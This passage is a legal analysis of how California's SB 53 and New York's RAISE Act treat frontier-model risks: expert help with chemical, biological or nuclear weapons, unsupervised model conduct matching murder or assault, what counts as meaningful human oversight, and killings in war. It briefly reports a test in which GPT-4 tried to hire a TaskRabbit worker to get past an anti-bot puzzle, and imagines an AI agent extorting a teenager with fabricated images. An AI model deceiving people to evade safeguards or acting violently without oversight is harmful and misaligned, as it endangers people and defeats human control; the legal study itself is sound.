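Suppose a frontier model gives attackers expert advice on using conventional explosives to break open storage tanks at a chemical plant, and the escaping gas kills 70 people in the nearby town. The attackers brought no poison with them, so whether the model helped with a chemical weapon depends on whether they turned the plant's chemicals into one.

California's Penal Code supports that view. Section 11417 treats the intentional release of a dangerous industrial chemical as use of a weapon of mass destruction when the person knowingly uses it to cause harm and puts people at risk of serious injury. Section 2332a would probably also treat the attack as chemical, because it includes any weapon "intended" to kill through the release of toxic chemicals. A California court could reasonably find that the model assisted in the release of a chemical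 weapon. In New York, the argument would depend more on the ordinary meaning of the words, and the developer could answer that the weapon was a bomb and the plant was its target.

The case for including the bombing of a nuclear plant is weaker. Section 2332a requires a weapon "designed" to release radiation and omits the words "or intended", which appear in its entry for chemicals. An ordinary explosive charge is not designed to release radiation. A different federal provision on radiological devices does include objects that someone intends to use for that purpose. Congress also expressly covered sabotage of a nuclear facility in its section on nuclear terrorism, alongside the use of radioactive material or a device. The AI laws have no equivalent language about facilities. Most people would describe the event as a bombing that caused a nuclear accident, and on that description the model's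 help falls outside the clause.

#### A drone that disperses an agent

The simplest case is a drone that sprays a nerve agent or a pathogen over a crowd. Even if the drone is an ordinary commercial model, it delivers a chemical or biological weapon, and expert help with the spraying is help with releasing that weapon.

Federal law goes further and can treat the equipment as part of the offense. The biological weapons definitions include any device specifically designed to deliver an agent, and the chemical ones include devices specifically designed to cause harm through toxicity. A drone built for either purpose would qualify. An unmodified farm drone carrying an agent in its tank probably would not, although the agent itself would. If the same drone carried a grenade instead of the tank, a model's help with building or flying it would fall outside the weapons-assistance clause.

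#### Incendiaries

Firebombs, which injure people mainly by heat, are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on the ordinary reading of those terms. Federal criminal law classes both incendiary and explosive bombs as destructive devices, and international law regulates incendiary weapons in a protocol to a treaty on certain conventional weapons.

A typical firebomb does not meet the Convention's test for a device, because its makers did not specifically design it to harm through toxicity. This is true even though many people who die in fires die from inhaling toxic gases. The usual subject of dispute is white phosphorus, which is poisonous and which armies use to make smoke and start fires. A white phosphorus device would be a chemical weapon if it relied on the poison rather than the burning to cause harm.

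#### A missile that could carry a nuclear warhead

Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Expert help with such a missile is not by itself help in creating a nuclear weapon. People call these missiles "nuclear-capable" because the missile and the nuclear weapon are different things. Similarly, the federal Atomic Energy Act's definition of an atomic weapon excludes the means of transporting or propelling the device if that means is a separable part.

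The surveillance definition offers some support for a wider reading because it includes any weapon with the "capability" to release radiation that causes death, but a missile with no warhead cannot do this by itself. The answer could change if the user had or was building a warhead and the model helped fit it to the missile. The help would then concern a working nuclear weapon, and the developer would have to argue that joining the two parts was neither creation nor release.

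### What "expert-level assistance" requires

Neither law explains whose expertise sets the standard for "expert-level" assistance. Because the term describes the assistance, the natural comparison is between what the model provides and what a human expert could provide. A general account of how nerve agents affect the body falls short of that. Identifying why a particular user's attempt failed and explaining how to correct it is much closer.

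On another reading, assistance is expert-level if it lets a novice do what previously only an expert could do. This fits fairly well with the Assembly privacy committee's explanation that the harms were chosen because each would once have required expert knowledge. The two readings usually give the same result, but they could differ when a series of simple explanations brings a novice a long way and no single answer is beyond a good student. A developer could say under the first reading that none of those answers was expert-level, whereas their combined effect would count under the second.

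A model's advice to an experienced chemist may be excellent and save two weeks of work, yet add little to what the chemist could have done anyway. The clause seems to cover this help, because it does not require the user to be a novice. Whether the help contributed enough to the deaths is a separate question of causation.

The clause also does not limit "expert" to specialists in CBRN weapons, and making a weapon can require skill in engineering or manufacturing as well as in chemistry or biology. An engineer's advice on a device for spreading an agent should therefore qualify. Equally expert advice on the casing of an ordinary bomb would still fall outside the clause.

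Wrong advice should not count merely because it sounds authoritative. Developers use their own tests to judge whether a model's help goes beyond what is already public. The clause contains no score or benchmark, so two companies could set different thresholds and both claim to follow it.

### What "creation or release" covers

Federal criminal statutes on weapons list many more prohibited acts than the AI laws, which list only "creation" and "release". The U.S. Code's *§ 229. Prohibited activities* forbids anyone to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, receive, stockpile, keep, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. It also forbids anyone to "assist or induce, in any way" someone else to do these things. The U.S. Code's *§ 175. Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* has a similar list and extends it to delivery systems.

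Creation ordinarily includes design as well as production. It probably also includes turning an existing substance into a usable weapon. California's Penal Code defines "weaponization" as the deliberate processing, preparation, packaging or synthesis of a substance for use as a weapon. Packaging a stolen chemical for an attack is a step in making the weapon, even if the attacker did not make the chemical.

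Whether help with acquisition counts depends on what the person acquires. Expert help in obtaining ingredients or equipment for a chemical weapon is help in creating it, since the user cannot finish the weapon without them. But buying or stealing a finished weapon neither creates nor releases it. On its plain words, the clause would therefore not cover a model that helped a group steal a complete nuclear weapon from a military base. If the model then helped the group set it off, coverage would depend on whether that counts as "release".

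A court would probably read "release" to include detonating a nuclear weapon, although the word suits a gas or a germ better. A developer would have some basis for arguing that release is narrower than use, because New York's crime of using a chemical or biological weapon lists "uses, deploys, releases" as three separate verbs. But criminal statutes often list overlapping verbs to close gaps, so New York's list is weak evidence that each has a separate meaning. The narrower reading would also have the odd result that a law naming nuclear weapons would cover help with building one but not with detonating it.

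Help with delivery counts if the delivery is part of getting the agent to the victims. Expert advice on flying a drone to spread an agent over a stadium is assistance in a release. Advice on driving a finished weapon across the country is harder to include, because the release has not begun and the federal statutes use separate terms for transfer and possession.

Targeting falls between the two. Advice on where and when to release an agent so that it reaches the most people affects the release directly and can require expertise, while choosing a city for its political importance affects only the attacker's aims. If a model supplied only a list of crowded events, its help would probably not be expert-level, so a court would not need to decide whether targeting is part of release. Recruiting members and raising money are even further removed, and a court would have to stretch the words "creation"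 and "release" to include them.

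## Acts without human supervision: when a model operating a weapon is covered

The unsupervised-conduct clause applies whatever weapon the model uses, but it has two conditions. The model must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. It is unclear how either condition applies to a model operating a weapon. Neither law specifies how much a human must do for oversight to be meaningful, or how to match a machine's behavior to crimes that depend on the offender's state of mind.

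### How much human involvement is meaningful

Neither California's act nor New York's defines any of the words in the first condition. Because the condition is worded as a negative list, it is met only if oversight, intervention and supervision are all missing. A developer could therefore show that the condition is not met by proving that a person supervised the model, even if that person never intervened.

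A lenient reading of "meaningful" requires only a human with a real role in the operation, even one who just presses the launch button. A stricter reading requires the human to have enough information, time and authority to change what the model does. The stricter reading fits the word better, because it is hard to call a role meaningful if it cannot affect the result. The developer's best reply is that California's legislators replaced "limited" with "no meaningful", which suggests that even weak oversight keeps conduct outside the clause.

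Under either reading, the clause does not cover strikes that a human approves with care. Suppose the model finds targets for an armed drone, and an operator studies the video each time before deciding whether to fire. The operator's decision is human intervention, so the clause does not apply, no matter how many people die.

The human might have only a veto, as when a model operating a drone announces a target and fires after 30 seconds unless the operator cancels. Supervising usually means watching someone else's work with the power to stop it, so a veto probably counts as supervision when a trained operator is watching and can see what the drone is about to hit. On the stricter reading, it would not count if one operator had to watch 200 drones at once or if the radio link had failed.

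The readings differ most when a human sets the mission and leaves, and here the stricter reading is more convincing. For example, someone might order the model to destroy every vehicle in an area, launch the drones and go home. That person is not supervising the attack, just as a manager who assigns a job and then leaves the country is not supervising the job. Nor is the person intervening, because to intervene is to step into something already under way. On the lenient reading, the order and the launch count as human involvement, so the clause would exclude nearly all autonomous weapons, because a person nearly always launches them. The clause would then cover little except models that attack without orders, and the loss-of-control clause probably covers many of those already.

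A narrower order makes the case harder to decide. If the person names one building and a time of attack, the drone works much like a cruise missile, and the developer could argue that a human made every decision that mattered. Still, nobody could stop the attack if a school group walked into the building.

An operator may also approve targets too fast to judge them, for example 400 in an hour, or one every nine seconds. On the lenient reading, those approvals keep the attack outside the clause, so a drone maker could avoid the clause by adding an approval button. On the stricter reading, coverage would depend on evidence of what the operator did. An operator who rejected one target in ten was affecting the result, but one who approved all 400 from a list of coordinates probably was not.

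"Meaningful human control", a phrase from the international debate on autonomous weapons, is probably a stricter standard than the wording of the two laws, because a person can oversee a weapon without controlling it.

The model's developer usually will not know which of these arrangements a customer has chosen. Since the definition concerns foreseeable risk, a developer that sells access to a drone maker has to consider how the drones might operate, including whether someone could switch off the approval step. A contract that requires a human to approve each strike lowers the risk, but not by much if the developer has reason to expect customers to ignore it.

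### Which acts count

A cyberattack is the simplest case because it does not have to match any crime. If an unsupervised model hacked into an army's missile battery and fired it at a town, the hacking alone would satisfy the second condition. The acts do not define "cyberattack", but the term in any ordinary sense includes taking over someone else's weapons through their software.

A model operating a weapon that its user already controls is covered only if the model's conduct matches one of the four crimes, most likely murder or assault. The acts do not specify whose criminal law applies, but each state's courts would presumably use their own. California's elements for murder and assault are in the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instructions, *CALCRIM No. 520. First or Second Degree Murder With Malice Aforethought* (2025) and *CALCRIM No. 915. Simple Assault* (2025). The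 New York State Senate's *Murder in the second degree* sets out New York's basic murder offense, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.00* sets out the state's lowest grade of assault.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Murder: the act | Causing a death without lawful excuse or justification | Causing a death |
| Murder: the mental state | Intent to kill, or deliberately doing something very likely to kill while knowing and disregarding the danger | Intent to kill, or recklessness that shows "depraved indifference to human life"; neither is necessary if the death occurs during certain felonies |
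| Assault: the act | An act that would directly and probably apply force to someone, with the present ability to do so; no injury necessary | Causing physical injury |
| Assault: the mental state | Acting willfully, while aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect the force | Intent to injure, recklessness, or criminal negligence with a deadly weapon or dangerous instrument |

If an unsupervised model deliberately flew explosives into a crowd in peacetime, its conduct would meet the physical elements of both crimes in both states. Whether a killing in war is lawfully justified is a separate question.

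Manslaughter is not on the list, but assault is, and it covers much of the same conduct. In New York, someone who recklessly kills people with an armed drone has also recklessly caused them physical injury, which is assault in the third degree. Even criminal negligence is enough if the weapon is deadly. A developer could object that third-degree assault is only a misdemeanor, and that legislators are unlikely to have meant it to cover killings they had left off the list. The higher degrees, set out in the New York State Senate's *Assault in the second degree* and in Law of Self Defense's *NY 120.10. Assault in the first degree*, mostly require intent. But the acts refer to "assault" without limiting it to the serious kinds, and the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries already excludes minor incidents.

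The clause also omits kidnapping and arson, so it usually does not cover a fire that destroys only property. If the fire killed people, New York could treat the deaths as murder without any intent to kill, because its felony-murder rule covers both arson and kidnapping. California has a similar rule for certain felonies.

Weapons offenses are different because they often come before any harm. Suppose a model ran an automated workshop without supervision and made illegal machine guns, and a buyer later used them to kill 60 people. Making and selling the guns would be a crime for a human, but not one of the four listed crimes. If the model had instead tricked a supplier into handing over explosives, that would be theft by false pretense, and the remaining question would be whether the later deaths arose from the same incident.

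### Crimes that need a state of mind

Murder and assault depend on what a person intended, knew, or at least should have realized. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, argues that an AI system can carry out the physical part of a crime, such as causing a vehicle collision, but cannot have a guilty mind. If a court applied that position strictly, no model's conduct could match murder, and the clause would cover little apart from cyberattacks. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect.

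The words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" let a court treat an AI system's act as unlawful if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, so legislators do not have to give the system any legal status. The legal scholar O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "Fictive Approach". O'Keefe expects the comparison to become strained as AI agents do things that no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A single model flying 300 drones is arguably an example, although a jury would have little trouble finding a human who killed people that way guilty of murder. The larger difficulty is that the statutes do not specify what the imagined human is thinking.

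Looking only at the outward act, without the mental element, would be easy for a court but would turn accidents into murder. Suppose a quarry uses a frontier model to fly explosives to a blasting site, and a faulty altitude sensor brings a drone down on a crowd. Nobody would call a human pilot a murderer for the same accident. A New York court opinion in Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part I* explains that the state's main homicide crimes all involve a death and differ in how blameworthy the killer is. Without the mental element, murder and manslaughter would be the same crime, yet the legislatures listed only murder.

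The clause also requires conduct that would "constitute the crime", and an act does not constitute a crime if it lacks one of the crime's elements. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) makes the broader objection that intent can be part of what makes behavior wrong. For example, taking someone else's suitcase from an airport carousel is either theft or a mistake, depending only on the traveler's intent.

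*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, cites a Rhode Island bill that was more explicit than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would have made developers liable when a model's conduct would "satisfy the elements" of negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. California and New York wrote only "a human", but they presumably meant a human with a mind.

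A court could instead infer the mental state from the model's behavior. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is plausibly, in large part, a plan or disposition to further a goal and avoid what frustrates it. They also argue that a system can have an intention without feeling anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses words like "want" about AI agents in a "purely behaviorist sense". *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) sets minimum requirements for intent that do not depend on a system's inner workings, partly so that courts can judge the owners and programmers of an algorithm that causes harm.

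Unlike the quarry drone, a model that follows people as they run, aims where the crowd is densest and comes back after a miss has behaved as a person who intends to kill would. The model's records could also be evidence of the knowledge that California requires when there is no intent to kill. For example, a log might show that the model identified 80 people inside the blast radius and then released the charge. A human with the same information would have known the danger.

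In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the opposite premise, that current AI programs have no intentions. But they want the law to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Under that presumption, the deaths of bystanders near a target would count as intentional whenever they were foreseeable. This is broader than the clause, because a human who failed to notice a foreseeable danger would often be guilty of manslaughter, not murder.

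Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states largely to protect human liberty, and that this reason does not apply to software. Their reasoning is still useful for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither act imprisons anyone because a model's conduct matched murder. The match only helps determine whether a company must assess and disclose a risk, so a court could infer intent from the model's behavior with less caution than in a murder trial. But companies face civil penalties and could fairly object if the test became so loose that they could not predict how it would apply.

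Another possibility is to look at the intent of the people behind the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses a proposal to focus on the "oblique or indirect intent" of an AI system's developers, which usually covers results they foresaw as practically certain but did not aim for. For the unsupervised-conduct clause, whoever deployed the weapon is the more natural person to examine. If that person ordered a massacre, it is easy to find an intent to kill.

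This approach fails when the model chooses the violence. Suppose a security company tells a model to clear trespassers from a warehouse, and the model does so by setting off explosives that kill 60 of them. The company did not want anyone to die, so its intent would not make the killings murder. Yet a harmful choice by an unsupervised model is the kind of danger the clause describes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds "a clear responsibility gap" in scenarios where an AI agent masterminds a crime, and considers treating human and AI actors as functionally equivalent as one remedy. The clause already does this for a limited purpose, by treating the model's conduct as if a human had committed it.

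Inferring the model's mental state from its behavior therefore fits the text best. Orders from the person who deployed the model would still be evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

### When a smaller system fires the weapon

Frontier models generally run on data-center hardware that a small drone could not carry. A frontier model would therefore likely plan the attack remotely, while a smaller onboard system steered the drone and released the weapon. The onboard system would usually be too specialized, or trained with too little computing power, to count as a frontier model. The developer could argue that the frontier model only planned the attack and that a system not covered by the act carried out the killing.

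This argument has little support in criminal law when the frontier model selects the targets and orders the attack. Under California's jury instruction on murder, an act can cause a death if it was a substantial factor, even if it was not the only factor. The assault instruction covers force applied indirectly, by causing an object or another person to touch the victim. A human who killed someone by sending coordinates to an automatic gun would be a murderer, and the clause requires judging the model's conduct as if a human had done it. The exclusion for harm done with other software applies only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

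The developer's position is better if the frontier model played a smaller part. If the model only chose an area to search and the onboard system picked the victims, coverage would depend on what information the model had. A human who sent armed drones into a crowded market to attack whatever moved would still be guilty of murder, but one who planned a patrol route without knowing that the drones were armed would not. If a frontier model wrote the targeting software a year earlier for engineers who then tested and installed it, its work looks much more like helping people than carrying out the attack.

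A model could also act through people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a puzzle designed to block bots. If a model hired a courier to deliver a package, and the courier did not know it was a bomb, the courier would have taken part in the attack without supervising it. A person who used a courier this way would be guilty of murder, so the clause should cover the model's conduct too.

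### Attacks that a person directs

The unsupervised-conduct clause does not cover an attack that a person stays in charge of. If a terrorist used a frontier model to coordinate 50 explosive drones but chose each target and could recall the drones at any time, the human involvement would clearly be meaningful. The weapons-assistance clause would not apply either, because the drones carried ordinary explosives. Unless the model escaped the control of its developer or user, the definition would not cover the attack even if it killed hundreds of people.

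The condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on GreaterWrong, describes the clause the same way and shortens it to "autonomous crime". If a hacker used a frontier model at every stage of an attack on a power grid but reviewed its work and decided what to do next, the clause would not cover the attack, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

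This result is surprising, given what California's legislators had read and written. The committee's analysis warned that state-sponsored groups and others could use AI to attack power grids. The act's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in a sentence about malicious uses and malfunctions. A lawyer could cite both to argue that the act covers hackers who direct a model closely. But findings cannot remove an express condition from a definition, and some malicious uses can still meet the condition, since a criminal can start an attack and leave the model to finish it.

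*Law-Following AI* imagines a group of cybercriminals who instruct an AI agent to find members of an online chat who have recently made large gains in cryptocurrency and to extort them. The agent picks a 16-year-old, works out his identity, makes fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to people he knows. The harm is far below the threshold, but the agent's conduct fits the clause if the criminals leave all of this to the agent, and does not if they review each victim and approve each threat.

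The definition thus leaves out bombing, hacking, extortion and theft when a person directs them. In practice, this gap may be narrower for hacking than for bombing. A model that can break into a power grid by itself can probably also help a hacker do it, so a developer that tests for the first ability will learn a lot about the second. Testing whether a model can fly an armed drone unsupervised would show much less about whether it can teach someone to build the explosive. Such tests could also miss a model that is dangerous only when an expert corrects its mistakes.

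## Killings that would be lawful in war

A soldier who intentionally kills enemy soldiers in battle ordinarily does not commit murder, because murder is an unlawful killing and many killings in war are lawful. Suppose an army uses a frontier model to attack an enemy barracks with no human supervision, and 60 soldiers die. The unsupervised-conduct clause covers the attack only if it would have been a crime, most likely murder, "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The clause does not specify whether this human is a soldier, a contractor or a civilian, and whether the attack would be a crime can depend on which.

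It probably doesn't matter that the battlefield is abroad. According to the New York State Senate's text, the RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Neither state's definition of catastrophic risk requires the victims to be in that state.

### Combatant privilege and its limits

Combatant privilege is the rule that a country may not prosecute a lawful combatant for killings that comply with the law of war. If an artillery officer shells a barracks, kills 60 soldiers and is captured the next day, the enemy can hold her as a prisoner of war but cannot try her for murder. The immunity applies even if her conduct broke the capturing country's own laws, according to *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023). It covers combatants on both sides of a war between states, including the side that started it.

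Only some fighters have the privilege. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law defines combatants as members of national armed forces or of organized groups under those forces' effective control. Combatants can still face trial for war crimes, even ones a superior ordered. The victim's status also matters. The law of war generally allows attacks on combatants but not on civilians, and *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) calls this distinction a core legal rule.

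A civilian who picks up a rifle and shoots an enemy soldier has no such protection. Opinio Juris' *The Non-Existent War Crime* (2008) quotes Gabor Rona's view that this civilian may be guilty of murder under domestic law without having violated the law of war. A killing in war is therefore lawful only if the killer has authority to fight and follows the rules of war.

A frontier model cannot be a combatant, because it is equipment and not a member of any armed force. But domestic law has a separate public-authority justification, which depends on whether a government lawfully authorized the act.

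### Wartime killing in state law

The public-authority justification makes otherwise criminal conduct lawful when someone acts under valid government authority. Lawfare gives the example of a police officer who shoots a suspect within the lawful limits of the job and does not face a murder charge.

The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for state legislatures, explicitly applies this idea to war. Under section 3.03, an act is justified if military law or the rules for "the lawful conduct of war" require or permit it. Hawaii adopted the same wording in section 703-303 of its Revised Statutes, *Execution of public duty*. According to the state's official *Commentary on §703-303*, the ordinary limits on deadly force do not apply to killings in the lawful conduct of war.

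California and New York have more general rules. California's Penal Code section 187 defines murder as an unlawful killing with malice aforethought. In *People v. Frye* (1992), a California appeals court decision, Justice Sparks explained that "unlawful" means only that there was no excuse or justification, and he gave killing an enemy in time of war as an example of a lawful homicide. The case was about a man who shot his drug dealer, so the remark about war is not binding, but it is clear and there is little reason to think a later court would reject it.

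An earlier version of California's justifiable homicide statute, *Section 196* (2012) of the Penal Code, gave soldiers some further support because it covered "public officers" who killed when necessary in the discharge of a legal duty. Legislators rewrote the section in 2019, and the current text, *CA Penal Code § 196* (2024), covers only peace officers and people acting under their command. The change is a weak basis for arguing that California removed any justification for wartime killing, since the new text deals with court judgments and police use of force, and Sparks took its example about war from a criminal law treatise, not from section 196.

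New York's basic murder offense does not include the word "unlawful", so a soldier would need the state's general justification defense. The New York Penal Law's *Justification; generally* (2014) covers conduct that is "required or authorized by law" and a public servant's reasonable exercise of official powers. An attorney general could argue that a justified killing still matches the crime because section 35.00, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Self Defense & Other Justifications*, calls justification only "a defense". But section 35.05 describes justified acts as conduct that would "otherwise" constitute an offense, which implies that they do not constitute one. The RAISE Act's test is whether the conduct would constitute a crime.

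### The al-Aulaqi memorandum

The Justice Department's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010) is the most detailed official analysis of whether a targeted killing is murder. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, wrote it about Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials considered a leader of al-Qaida in the Arabian Peninsula. The military and the CIA were each planning a possible operation to kill him. An American drone strike killed him in 2011.

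The main legal obstacle was section 1119 of the federal criminal code, which forbids Americans to murder other Americans abroad and has no stated exception for soldiers or intelligence officers. Congress passed it in 1994, after an American teacher was murdered in South Korea and neither country's courts could try the suspect, another American who had returned home.

The government's lawyers began with the federal definition of murder, which, like California's, requires an "unlawful" killing. They cited section 187 and *Frye* to show that a killing is not unlawful if it has a traditional justification, such as public authority. They found nothing in the history of section 1119 to suggest that Congress had wanted to exclude public authority while keeping the other justifications.

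The lawyers then concluded that a military strike on al-Aulaqi would be a lawful act of war. Congress had authorized force against the organizations responsible for the September 11 attacks, and the strike would be part of the resulting armed conflict with al-Qaida. The military had also promised to follow the law of war. It would accept a surrender, and the officer launching the weapon would have to abort if the expected civilian casualties became disproportionate. The lawyers quoted an official as saying that the law of war does not prohibit advanced weapons such as pilotless aircraft if forces use them lawfully. No officer would watch the final approach of a weapon controlled by an unsupervised model, so an army would need another way to stop a disproportionate attack.

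The CIA analysis is more useful for thinking about a model. The Justice Department accepted that CIA officers lack combatant privilege because they are not members of the armed forces, and that other countries could prosecute them. It still concluded that a CIA strike complying with the law of war would not be an unlawful killing under section 1119. If that is correct, a killing can be lawful under domestic law even if the killer is not a combatant.

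One critic, quoted in emptywheel's *the awlaki killing really was done just on presidential authority* (2014), argued that the CIA needed another source of authority because Congress's authorization of military force did not apply to it. The memorandum also has limited weight in a state court, because it is the executive branch's legal advice about its own operations and its conclusions are limited to the facts that the agencies provided.

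### Which human the clause means

The words "a human" could plausibly mean either an ordinary person with no authority to fight (the civilian reading) or someone with the position and authority of whoever is using the model (the same-role reading). Under the same-role reading, an army's model is compared with a soldier.

A civilian who flew explosives into a barracks would commit murder even in wartime. Under the civilian reading, the clause would therefore cover nearly every deliberate autonomous attack by any army. The text gives this reading some support because it refers only to "a human", without specifying a rank or role. The reading also fits the purpose of the two acts, since a model that can destroy a barracks by itself is dangerous whoever owns it. And if the clause already excluded lawful military killings, it is unclear why legislators needed a separate exclusion for lawful activity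 of the federal government.

The same-role reading replaces only the model with a human and keeps the war, the target and the orders the same. Theft shows why this reading is more natural. Suppose a bank lets an unsupervised model move money on customers' instructions. A bank employee who followed the same instructions would not be a thief, though a stranger who moved the money without permission would be. If the clause ignored the model's permission to act, it would treat routine banking as theft.

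A supporter of the civilian reading could distinguish a customer's permission, which is a fact about the transaction, from a soldier's status, which is a fact about the person. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem. On the Justice Department's account of the CIA, government authority can make a killing lawful even if the person who carries it out has no combatant status. Such authority is much closer to the bank customer's permission than to a soldier's status.

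The federal-activity exclusion does not show that the civilian reading is right either. It applies to the whole definition, including expert help with CBRN weapons, harm from a model that has evaded control, and cyberattacks, which the unsupervised-conduct clause covers whether or not they amount to a crime. The exclusion would therefore still apply to much else if lawful killings were already outside the clause.

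The al-Aulaqi memorandum discusses a federal statute with similar wording. Section 956(a) forbids conspiring in the United States to commit an act abroad that "would constitute the offense of murder" if it took place in certain areas under American jurisdiction. The memorandum concludes that imagining a different place does not turn an otherwise lawful killing into murder. The comparison with the state laws is imperfect, because section 956(a) changes only the place, so a soldier is still a soldier, whereas the state laws change who is acting. The memorandum also cites a statement by Senator Joe Biden, who introduced the provision, that it was not meant for authorized government actions. No similar statement is known from the history of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

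The text better supports the same-role reading, because whether a killing "would constitute the crime of murder" depends on whether it was lawful, and in war a court cannot decide that without knowing under whose authority the killer acted. No court is known to have ruled on the question, so a cautious developer might prepare for either reading.

### Five users of the same weapon

The table applies both readings to one example, in which an unsupervised model deliberately attacks a barracks and kills 60 soldiers. For the four users fighting a war, the attack otherwise follows the law of war.

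| Who uses the model | Civilian reading | Same-role reading | Federal-activity exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US forces | Murder | Not murder | Applies |
| An allied military | Murder | Probably not murder | Does not apply |
| A hostile state's military | Murder | Uncertain, but probably not murder | Does not apply |
| An armed group | Murder | Murder | Does not apply |
| A private security firm | Murder | Murder, unless it fights as part of an armed force | Does not apply, unless the attack counts as federal activity |

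The choice of reading makes little difference for American forces, because the exclusion removes their lawful strikes anyway. It matters much more for allied soldiers, who have combatant privilege in a war between states and can rely on their own country's authorization in a civil war. *Frye* refers to "valid public authority" without specifying whose, and a California court would probably accept that of a friendly government. New York's text is harder to apply because "public servant" is an odd description of a foreign soldier, so the developer would do better to argue that the law of war authorized the killing.

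The hostile state is the most difficult of the five. If the barracks were American and enemy soldiers had attacked it lawfully, combatant privilege would protect them from a murder trial in California, because the Geneva Conventions are treaties that bind state courts. But immunity from trial does not always make an act lawful. An ambassador who fatally shoots a spouse, for example, commits murder even if immune from prosecution.

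Combatant privilege is closer to a justification than an ambassador's immunity is, because it protects only killings that comply with the law of war. On that view, the attack on the American barracks would fall outside the clause. An attorney general could answer that "killing an enemy", the example in *Frye*, presumably meant an enemy of the United States, and that California has never treated a hostile government's orders as public authority. A state court might well be reluctant to hold that the legislature did not have in mind harm like a model's killing of 60 American soldiers.

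Members of armed groups such as insurgents generally have no combatant privilege, so governments can prosecute them for attacks that would be lawful for a soldier, as Just Security explains. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes an exception for certain struggles against colonial rule, alien occupation and racist regimes, but the United States has not joined it.

American courts have applied the general rule. In *United States v. Irek Hamidullin*, a fighter linked to the Taliban and the allied Haqqani network claimed combatant immunity for his part in a 2009 attack in Afghanistan. The trial judge ruled that neither group qualified under the Third Geneva Convention and barred that defense. A jury convicted him on all charges, and he received multiple life sentences. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2018. In another case, described by the ICRC, people accused of supporting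 fighters in Syria argued that the fighters were waging lawful war against Bashar al-Assad's government. Prosecutors replied that combatant immunity could not apply in a civil war or to foreign terrorist organizations.

On either reading, the clause would therefore cover an insurgent group's attack on a government barracks, but the same-role reading would exclude an identical attack by the government on an insurgent base. A developer that sells only to armies still has to consider whether insurgents could obtain the model.

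A private security firm usually has no more authority to kill than any civilian. Its guards may use deadly force to defend themselves or others, and if a model did only what a guard could lawfully do, its conduct would not amount to murder on either reading. Attacking a barracks goes far beyond such defense. The firm has a stronger legal position if it fights under an army's effective control, because its employees might then count as combatants.

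The legal scholar Chehtman argues that members of private military companies should have some form of immunity in asymmetrical wars. The al-Aulaqi memorandum doesn't settle their legal position, because it expressly sets aside cases in which a private party claims that an official authorized a crime.

### Unlawful and mistaken strikes

If the soldiers in the barracks surrendered and the model killed them anyway, the clause would cover the attack on both readings. The Justice Department cited a standard criminal law treatise and an 1868 Minnesota case, *State v. Gut*, for the point that a soldier who intentionally kills a prisoner of war commits murder. The legal scholar Dehn argues that American forces must comply with the law of war to justify acts that military law would otherwise punish as murder, maiming or assault.

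A model's operator could not make the killing of prisoners lawful by including it in the mission instructions. In *Calley v. Callaway* (1975), a federal appeals court reasoned that an order to kill unresisting Vietnamese would have been illegal, and would have been no defense for a soldier who knew or should have known it was illegal.

Civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. The law of war prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a strike on a large barracks killed 55 soldiers and three civilians outside the gate, a human who ordered it might have acted lawfully.

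Suppose the model mistakes a line of trucks for a military convoy and kills 60 refugees. The law of war judges an attack by the information reasonably available at the time, after the attacker has taken feasible precautions. If a careful soldier with the same images would have made the same mistake, the attack was probably lawful and the soldier would not have committed murder. On the same-role reading, the clause would then not cover the killings.

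The developer would have to show that the law allowed an attack on what the model had detected, not just that the model had classified the trucks as military. In *People v. Cardone* (1986), New York's highest court held that a defendant's belief that his conduct was authorized did not entitle him to a justification instruction. If the model had ignored obvious signs that the passengers were civilians, a human in its place might be guilty only of manslaughter, which is not a listed crime. The killings could still match assault in New York or, in an extreme case, murder.

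These possibilities limit how much a developer gains from the same-role reading, because the developer assesses catastrophic risk before anyone knows which strikes will be lawful. An army's promise to follow the law of war lowers the risk of an unlawful attack, but the developer still has to consider whether the model can recognize a surrender or tell refugees from soldiers.

### How this differs from the federal-activity exclusion

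The federal-activity exclusion applies only to the United States government. A lawful killing can fall outside the list of crimes whoever carried it out, and the killer's identity matters only because it affects whether the killing was lawful. An allied army's strike, or even an enemy's, could therefore fall outside the definition although neither is federal activity.

In another respect, the exclusion is broader. The lawfulness of a killing matters only where the clause requires conduct that matches murder or assault, and the clause has no such requirement for cyberattacks. Suppose an ally's unsupervised model hacked an enemy air-defense network during a war, caused its missiles to explode and killed 60 soldiers. The clause would cover the attack even if it were lawful. If American forces had lawfully done the same thing, the exclusion would apply.

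## The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government

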